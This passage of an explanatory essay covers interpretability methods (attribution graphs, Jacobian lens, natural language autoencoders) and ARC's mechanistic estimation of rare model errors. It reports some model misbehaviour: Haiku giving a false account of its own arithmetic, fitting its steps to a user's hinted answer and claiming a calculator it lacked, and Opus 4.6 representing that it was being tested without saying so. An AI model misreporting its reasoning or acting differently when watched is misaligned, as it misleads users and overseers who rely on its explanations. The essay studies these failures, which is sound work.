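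The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of an activation will use concepts people recognise, and it often does. But different sets of features may rebuild the same activations equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise treating any one set as a valid approximation rather than as the network's true features.

Researchers next label each feature by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly and naming what they have in common. They may also look at which output words the feature makes more likely. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words in the input, and features in late layers tend to promote particular words in the output, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from an automated system,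 but generally found human labels more reliable. Either way, a label such as "falling temperature" is a hypothesis based on examples.

### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one place in the network. It doesn't explain how an MLP turned one activation into the next, and for that researchers use a *transcoder*. This has the same two halves and a similar penalty, but it takes in what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out:

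‖h_out − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h_in).

The features in z now replace the MLP's own units. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones, so they didn't have to trace the same feature again at every layer. For Haiku they trained one with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

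Researchers build a *replacement model* by swapping a model's MLPs for the transcoder, so that the result is made largely of parts that people can label. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts. That is impressive for a network made of such different parts, but researchers can use the replacement to explain a particular answer only if it gives the same answer.

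Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for one prompt at a time. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two networks reach the output in the same way.

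From the local replacement, researchers draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In the made-up unit that received 2 for a raised heart rate, with a weight of 0.5, the arrow from heart rate would have a strength of 1.0. The arrow from low temperature would have a strength of 0.8.

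Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, a practised person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. This is too slow to help the doctor while she waits, but a hospital could commission it for a sample of past cases.

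Because the attention patterns are copies, the graph shows what information passed from one token to another but not why the model moved it. This omission matters in one of the cases below.

### Changing a feature

A graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are still hypotheses. To test them, researchers weaken, strengthen or swap a group of features in the original model and compare the effect with the graph's predictions.

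Lindsey and colleagues introduce this by having Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answers "Austin". It might have identified Texas first, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

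When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Then they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

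An intervention of this kind tests whether removing a supposed reason changes the verdict. A circuit has to pass this test before anyone can call it the model's reason. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before they measured the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the result. But they often had to push features well beyond their natural strength. To make Haiku give synonyms where the prompt asked for antonyms, they needed six times the normal activation. A network may behave differently when its features are pushed that far. Stricter tests exist, but false explanations can pass some of those too.

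### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. In the attribution graph, several parallel paths lead to this answer. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path deals only with the last digits. In that path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95.

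The feature labels are better supported here than usual because the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. This gave them a complete record of what each feature responds to for this kind of problem.

The interventions mostly fitted the graph. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for last digits weakened and the path for size stayed largely intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Haiku did not consistently replace the suppressed digit with the other number's last digit. That rule fits the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would have given 92 when the final 9 was suppressed, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and Haiku answered 91.

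The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, and nothing like the method Haiku had described.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which were written by people who carry the 1. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained a choice with a general theory of why people choose stockings.

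A user who saw only the answer and the explanation would conclude that Haiku has a procedure that works for numbers of any length. The paths in the graph don't support that conclusion, because they combine a memorised table of last digits with rough estimates of size. If the user took the explanation as evidence of the model's competence, which is Goldman's indirect use of an argument, he would be judging a method that Haiku did not use.

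The same feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Haiku predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone checking the citation might have assumed that Haiku had memorised it.

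### A diagnosis behind a question

In the medical case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked which one other symptom they should check for, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances.

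A doctor would recognise this as a question about preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt does not contain the word, but features for preeclampsia were already active when Haiku began its answer, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. The preeclampsia features received input from features for the patient's condition and activated features for further signs of the disease, such as visual problems and protein in the urine.

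When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. Haiku's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. Features for those disorders had also been active on the original prompt, so the intervention seems to have shifted Haiku to a rival diagnosis it already represented.

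Haiku's written reasoning was not false this time. But Haiku wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia only after it had suggested the question, so a reader could not have known whether the diagnosis had led to the question or whether Haiku had added it to justify a question it often suggests for pregnant patients. The intervention is evidence that the diagnosis led to the question. The graph also showed a rival diagnosis that the answer had left out, and how much each sign had contributed. Pregnancy had by far the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, the headache and the liver enzymes mattered less.

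A doctor who learned that the blood pressure cuff was faulty could see from those weights that the suggestion had lost one of its main supports. She might also worry about the heavy weight on pregnancy, since a model that linked most illness in pregnant women to preeclampsia would produce a similar graph. She would have to test the model on other patients' cases to find out whether it does that.

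The case has a textbook answer, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against concluding that such tools make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. Their results were less clear for a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and wrote, among its reasons, that it could indicate a heart attack or a related emergency. Features for such emergencies promoted the answer, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether Haiku had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other, although its written reasons sounded as confident as they did for the pregnant woman.

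### Working backwards from a hint

Haiku can't directly calculate the cosine of a large number such as 23,423. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to find this cosine and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps, gave the cosine as about 0.8, and arrived at 4.

Haiku's written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the graph runs from the answer in the user's hint back to the cosine. Features for the hinted 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which Haiku then presented as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.) Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8.

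The researchers also changed the hint, and Haiku consistently produced steps that led to whatever number the user had suggested. They compared this with a problem Haiku can solve, the square root of 0.64. For this problem, the graph showed Haiku taking the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the right answer whatever the hint was, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

If Haiku's answer matches any number the user suggests, the match is worthless to him as a second opinion, just as the consultant's agreement was when she went along with her colleague's note. This is hard to see from the written steps, which look like an independent calculation that confirmed his own. A doctor who types "I suspect sepsis" before asking a model for its opinion could face the same problem.

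Changing the hint and comparing the answers could have revealed this dependence without looking inside the model. The graph also showed where in the reasoning the hint entered. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, and they concede that their experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work when nobody suspects anything. They also could not explain why Haiku used the hint. The reason is probably in how the attention layers selected it, but the graph treats that selection as fixed.

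In a third version, without the hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the answer appeared to be a guess. But the method may have missed some of Haiku's computation, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions that moved the answer away from 0.8.

### Putting activations into words

Attribution graphs are expensive. Barez and colleagues put the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized open model from Google, at about 3,844 hours on a high-end H100 chip, and they list only three further studies or extensions that use the technique. Much recent work instead tries to translate a single activation directly into words. The tools differ in what they produce and how:

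| Tool | Takes in | Gives out | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | An activation | A ranked list of tokens | Applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer |
| Tuned lens | An activation | A ranked list of tokens | First applies a correction for that layer, trained to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of tokens that it tends to promote, now or later | Uses the average effect of that layer on later outputs |
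| Patchscopes | An activation and a prompt | Free text | Inserts the activation into the prompt and lets the model continue |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | An activation and a question | An answer in words | Uses a model fine-tuned on activations paired with questions and answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A written description, and an activation rebuilt from it | Trains one model to describe and another to rebuild |

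The logit lens dates from 2020. It works fairly well near the end of a network, but earlier layers may encode information in a different form, which the final step cannot decode. The tuned lens corrects for this, but because it is trained to match the final answer, it tends to skip the intermediate steps researchers want to see.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to avoid both problems. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation at one token t would alter the final layer at that token and at every later token t′. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

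J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts that estimate into a score for every token. Because J_ℓ is averaged over many texts, it separates a general disposition to produce a word from the activation's effect in one particular text.

Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they confirmed the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one, they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Sonnet answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

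In another experiment, Sonnet had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" in the later layers and "seven" in layers after that. The lens therefore showed an intermediate result and the order of the steps, even though the written output contained only the sentence.

The lens is much less informative when a concept is missing from it. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective, and Sonnet correctly supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three places in the same passage. Sonnet had evidently used the part of speech both times. So if "infection" is missing from the lens, a doctor can't conclude that infection played no part in the score. The lens also works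 only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the network its lists are mostly noise.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation h into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, learns to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Both are trained to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². This is the reconstruction term of a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of feature strengths. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

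The method helped the researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before the reply began. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside replies still in the original language. The method also revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested without saying so.

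The researchers also tested the descriptions by intervention. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break suggested that Opus planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Opus's activation. When they added the difference at a high enough strength, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but they count the intervention as successful only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

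The descriptions can also contain falsehoods. A verbaliser might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even if the details are invented, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, so they give more weight to themes and recurring claims. The training objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. For that, the researchers rely on starting the training with summaries of texts written by another Claude model, and on penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far.

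Barez and colleagues raise the more general doubt that a verbaliser may work out from the activation roughly what the input was, and then guess what any reader would guess about it. They cite research showing that one can solve standard tests of verbalisers without access to the model's activations. In another study they cite, AI agents with activation-reading tools were no better than agents with only the transcript at predicting how a model would behave in different circumstances. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a more favourable result on a narrower task, in which agents with their tool were better than agents without it at finding out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

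This doubt is serious for the doctor. If a verbaliser described the sepsis model's activation as "a preterm infant with signs of infection", it might have recovered the model's assessment, or only the nursing notes, which she has already read, and drawn its own conclusion from them. To find out whether the score depended on an assessment of infection, researchers would have to change the part of the activation thought to represent that assessment and see whether the score fell.

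## From a mechanism to an estimate of reliability

Suppose the researchers make that change and the score falls. They can now tell the doctor that the score depended on an assessment of infection, and that the assessment depended on the baby's temperature and breathing. She then knows what tonight's score was based on, but she doesn't know how often a model that works this way is wrong.

The usual way to find out is to count errors. That works well when errors are common. If a model misses one infection in ten, a hospital will notice within a few dozen cases. Rare errors are harder. Suppose the hospital has tried the model on n infected babies and the model has recognised every infection. If the true rate of misses were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

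(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the model has been tested on 300 infected babies without a miss, it could still miss as many as one in a hundred. To lower that bound to one in a million, the hospital would need to test it on 3 million infected babies without a miss. Even then, the bound would hold only for babies like those in the sample.

A single ward can tolerate one-in-a-million errors. They matter more to people who worry that a model will occasionally do something disastrous, because a failure that is very rare among test cases can become common when conditions change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives this as the main reason for studying tiny probabilities.

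### Three conditions at once

Knowing how a system works can get round this limit, as an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows. The center, ARC for short, is a research group that develops mathematical methods for explaining neural networks, and Hilton works there. The example involves a program that checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm if one is catastrophic. Suppose someone looks inside and finds that the alarm goes off only when three conditions hold together. Suppose they also find that the conditions are independent, so that one of them holding makes the others no more likely. If each condition holds once in a million outputs, the probability of an alarm is

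10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by waiting for alarms would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure only has to estimate the three separate probabilities, which takes about 3 million. (That gives a very rough figure, since a million samples will contain each condition only about once. Ten times as many would give a decent one, and would still be a trivial number beside 10¹⁸.)

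So few samples are enough only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the first condition holds, some common cause makes the other two hold as well. The probability of an alarm is then at least 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than under independence. The 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, because the first condition would hold in only about three of them. Anyone who quotes the lower number is therefore vouching for a claim about structure that can't be checked with those samples. Similarly, a sepsis model that misses an infection only when its separate paths for temperature, breathing and blood values all fail could be extremely reliable, unless extreme prematurity disables all three at once.

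### Deducing instead of counting

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows deductively from the structure of the model, so the estimate has to include the reason the model answers correctly. Sampling is inductive. From a thousand correct answers, we infer that something makes the model answer correctly, without learning what it is.

ARC applies this very strictly. For example, a network that takes a string of 20 bits has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tests. A sampling estimator would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural evidence about the untested inputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for them. ARC believes that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation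 of why. But the mechanistic estimator is not allowed to answer 1 until it has that explanation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not let a mechanistic estimator assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. This rule would be absurd in everyday life. A doctor who has seen a hundred babies recover on an antibiotic should expect the next one to recover, whether or not she knows how the drug works. Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) justifies the rule for models on the grounds that training has heavily optimised their weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. Winer therefore applies the rule to every part of the model as well as to the whole. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they do so on the rest.

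He is content to learn about the outside world by sampling, and there is no alternative, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help or relationship advice.

The sepsis model has the same limitation. Its circuit might show that the score rises when the temperature falls and the breathing pauses, but only patient data can show how often those signs accompany infection in preterm babies. Inspection would therefore give the hospital an estimate of how often the model will be wrong for a given mix of patients. The hospital still needs patient records to determine that mix, but it doesn't need records of the model's past judgments. A ward with smaller babies could use its own figures to calculate a new error rate without waiting for the model to make mistakes there.

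The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC's rule of thumb, which it describes as not entirely correct, is that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling. Winer points out that a mechanistic method may choose at random which parts of a system to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the parts it skipped.

### The matching sampling principle

Random samples are usually representative, so sampling is hard to beat. ARC nevertheless conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*:

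For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is a short explanation π with which G, at every tolerance ε > 0,

1. takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
2. satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]];
3. is mechanistic.

M is the design of the network, θ is the list of its weights, and M_θ is the resulting network. Its input has two parts, c and x, both random strings of bits. G has to estimate E_x[M_θ(c, x)], the network's average output over all values of x while c stays fixed. If the output is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the error rate. Var_x is the variance of the output over the same values of x, and E_c is an average over all values of c. The explanation π can be at most roughly as long as θ.

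The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 samples. For a network that is wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the sampling estimate will typically be off by √(0.0001 × 0.09) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. G has to be at least this accurate in about the time that sampling takes.

The context c rules out a trivial solution in which π contains only the average output and G returns it. Because π has to work for many values of c, it must contain information that helps answer many questions about the network. ARC can require this only on average over random contexts, since no short explanation could help with every question an adversary might pick.

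ARC argues for the principle by saying that a large departure from what a simple analysis predicts must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a program will output 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that two parts of the program use the same input, which makes their results correlated. The explanation can include this, and G can correct for it. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits of the input matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the explanation includes only which ten bits matter, and G uses its running time to check the combinations.

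This makes the principle plausible, but it can't be proved exactly as stated because its third condition is informal. Even if true, it would guarantee only that an explanation exists, which is little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an explaining algorithm follows the network's training and builds up π in about the time that training takes.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He illustrates the present gap with GPT-5.6, OpenAI's language model. Anyone can measure how often it solves randomly generated simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict the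 rate by analysing how the model works.

ARC's stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator would always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, has turned out to be false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where an estimator does beat sampling by that much, but also a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found. The counterexample doesn't contradict the original principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling.

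### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, on which people can try to produce such estimates. One of them has ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to pick the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs.

The network has two units. ARC built a perfect version of it by hand, which is easier to follow. After both numbers have gone in, the first unit holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second unit holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. A negative amount becomes 0. When the first unit is active, the network picks the first number as the smaller, and when the second unit is active, it picks the second number. For the numbers 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, so the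 network correctly picks 3.

Training produced weights with the same pattern of signs but slightly different sizes. ARC showed that the trained network in effect compares a₀ times the first number with a₁ times the second, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

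The network can therefore go wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. ARC draws both numbers from a standard bell curve, so if we plot each pair as a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The pairs that the network gets wrong lie in two thin wedges next to the line where the numbers are equal. The angles of the wedges add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

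1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. The deduction took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The deduction also shows where the errors are, so somebody who planned to use the network on pairs of nearly equal numbers would know not to, despite its high average accuracy. Similarly, the doctor could infer from her knowledge of the blood test that a consultant who relied on the test would tend to miss early infections.

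ARC also asks whether this amounts to a full understanding, and it answers by counting *surprise* in bits. A fact that was as likely as not to be otherwise counts as 1 bit, and a fact with a chance of 1 in 2,048 counts as 11. The purpose is to penalise an explanation that relies on a long list of lucky facts, since such an explanation leaves most of the mystery in place. The count for this network is:

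| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights that carry activations to the next step is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients are equal to one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

The error rate adds almost no surprise, because it follows nearly exactly from these facts. ARC counts an understanding as full if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. It judges 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to push the coefficients towards equality. But ARC gives no measurement of how much optimisation training did, so the claim to full understanding is weaker than the estimate of the error rate, which anyone can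 check by running the network.

### From 32 weights to 432

ARC examined the ten-weight network more or less by brute force, one region at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so this method soon becomes impossible. The next network has 32 weights, picks the second largest of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to reduce the number of cases it had to check. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the ten-weight one.

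ARC could not do the same for a network with 432 weights, which picks the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of the network's 16 units are quite readable. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one (or 0 if those are all negative). Others compare the latest number with the largest so far when one particular position is left out, which helps find the second largest. ARC used this idea to design a 22-unit network by hand, which was right 99% of the time. But the analysis covers only five of the trained network's 16 units, most of the others have too many strong connections to separate, and ARC had no way to handle the errors in its approximations. In January 2026, it publicly challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically and do as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

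Readers of the forum LessWrong took it up. The first, in *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, found a formula for four of the units that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations. It used the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. This reader called the explanation far from complete and had not looked at ten of the other units. Another reader found that the network made no mistakes once every number except the two largest was replaced with zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. Someone then asked this second reader to turn the analysis into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied that they were getting close and posted a further analysis, but the thread contains no estimate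 that anyone has compared with sampling.

The challenge still appears to be open. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure a network has learned.

The replies show that one can describe a circuit well without knowing its error rate. A formula that fits four units almost perfectly does not measure how often the network's answer is wrong. Similarly, the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the pregnant patient shows that Haiku's suggestion depended on preeclampsia, but not how often suggestions reached this way are good. Haiku is also vastly larger than a network with 432 weights.

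### Proofs that assume the worst

An earlier project, which ARC funded, aimed for guarantees instead of estimates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Each had to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

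The researchers worked out how one of the networks did this, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the weight by about 3.4, and then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The researchers used this account to devise 102 ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

The simplest proof ignores the account and runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but it would be hopeless for a network with longer inputs. The shorter proofs use what the researchers know about the network to skip most of the cases. One, for example, relies on their having shown that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the rest. Wherever their knowledge runs out, they have to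 assume that the unexplained part does as much damage as it possibly could. The results, averaged over the 151 networks, include these:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Intermediate | The division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Short | The whole account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
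| Short, with one step removed | The account, except that some parts barely vary with certain inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The intermediate proof needs about 4 million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantees deteriorate quickly for proofs shorter than that. More understanding made the proofs shorter, but the bounds became looser because the understanding was not entirely faithful to the network. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. Several of the short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, and these gave better guarantees for networks that came closer to behaving that way. The relationship was loose, with faithfulness accounting for about 41% of the variation in the bounds in the clearest case.

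These proofs are attractive as evidence because, if the researchers have misunderstood the network, the guarantee is low but still true. A persuasive explanation of a circuit can't produce a high guarantee unless the weights support it.

Shortening a proof can cause small errors to accumulate. To shorten a proof further, Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights that the network multiplies together. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but they had no account of how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. That was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, if 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum will typically be around 100, but a proof that covers every possibility must allow for 10,000.

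Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They call this *structureless* noise, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case. That would mean giving up the guarantee and presuming that errors without a pattern mostly cancel. ARC's mechanistic estimates rely on presumptions of this kind.

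### Networks that have learned nothing

Such a presumption is safest in a network whose weights are entirely random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any input. The networks consisted of layers of the weighted-sum units described earlier.

The calculation starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. At each layer it tracks the average activation of each unit, how pairs of units vary together and, in more elaborate versions, how larger groups do. These quantities are called *cumulants*. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, all cumulants beyond the averages and the pairs are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. In a wide random network they are small,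 so the calculation can leave out most of the higher cumulants.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, this method reaches the same accuracy as sampling in less time, with a saving proportional to the number of units per layer. In experiments with 256 units per layer, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, since nobody has tuned the code for the hardware.

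The results for rare events bear most directly on the limit of 3/n. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. If this happens once in 570,000 inputs, almost every set of 5,695 samples will contain no examples, and a set that contains one will give an estimate 100 times too high. At probabilities this low, their mechanistic method, which uses the model's weights, was typically off by less than 30%.

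A random network doesn't do anything useful, however. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the remaining step, to trained networks, is likely to be much harder. Training can make particular relationships among larger groups of units important, and the method leaves these out. ARC hopes to supply them as advice that it updates throughout training. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but none of these involves anything learned either. The estimates for random networks can also still be improved, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for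 better ones, beginning with networks that have eight hidden layers.

There is some evidence about trained language models, and it is less encouraging. In his talk, Hilton describes tests on small models with up to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular rare word, using about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that used the model's internal activations did better than plain sampling, but the best results came from treating the model as a black box, concentrating the sampling on inputs likely to produce the word, and then correcting for the bias. Hilton grants that even the best internal method looked only at the model's last layer, so these tests don't show what a deeper analysis could achieve.

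### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

The explanation of the ten-weight network fits on a page, but ARC does not expect that to be typical. It believes the structures in large networks will generally be far too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore imagines π as a text in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. The estimator G would take π as input, and people would see only the result. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

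Suppose this worked for the sepsis model. The doctor might learn that a score this high is wrong one time in 400 for babies with readings like these, and that this figure comes from the model's weights and data about babies. It is not obvious that her trust in the model would then be based on anyone's understanding of it.

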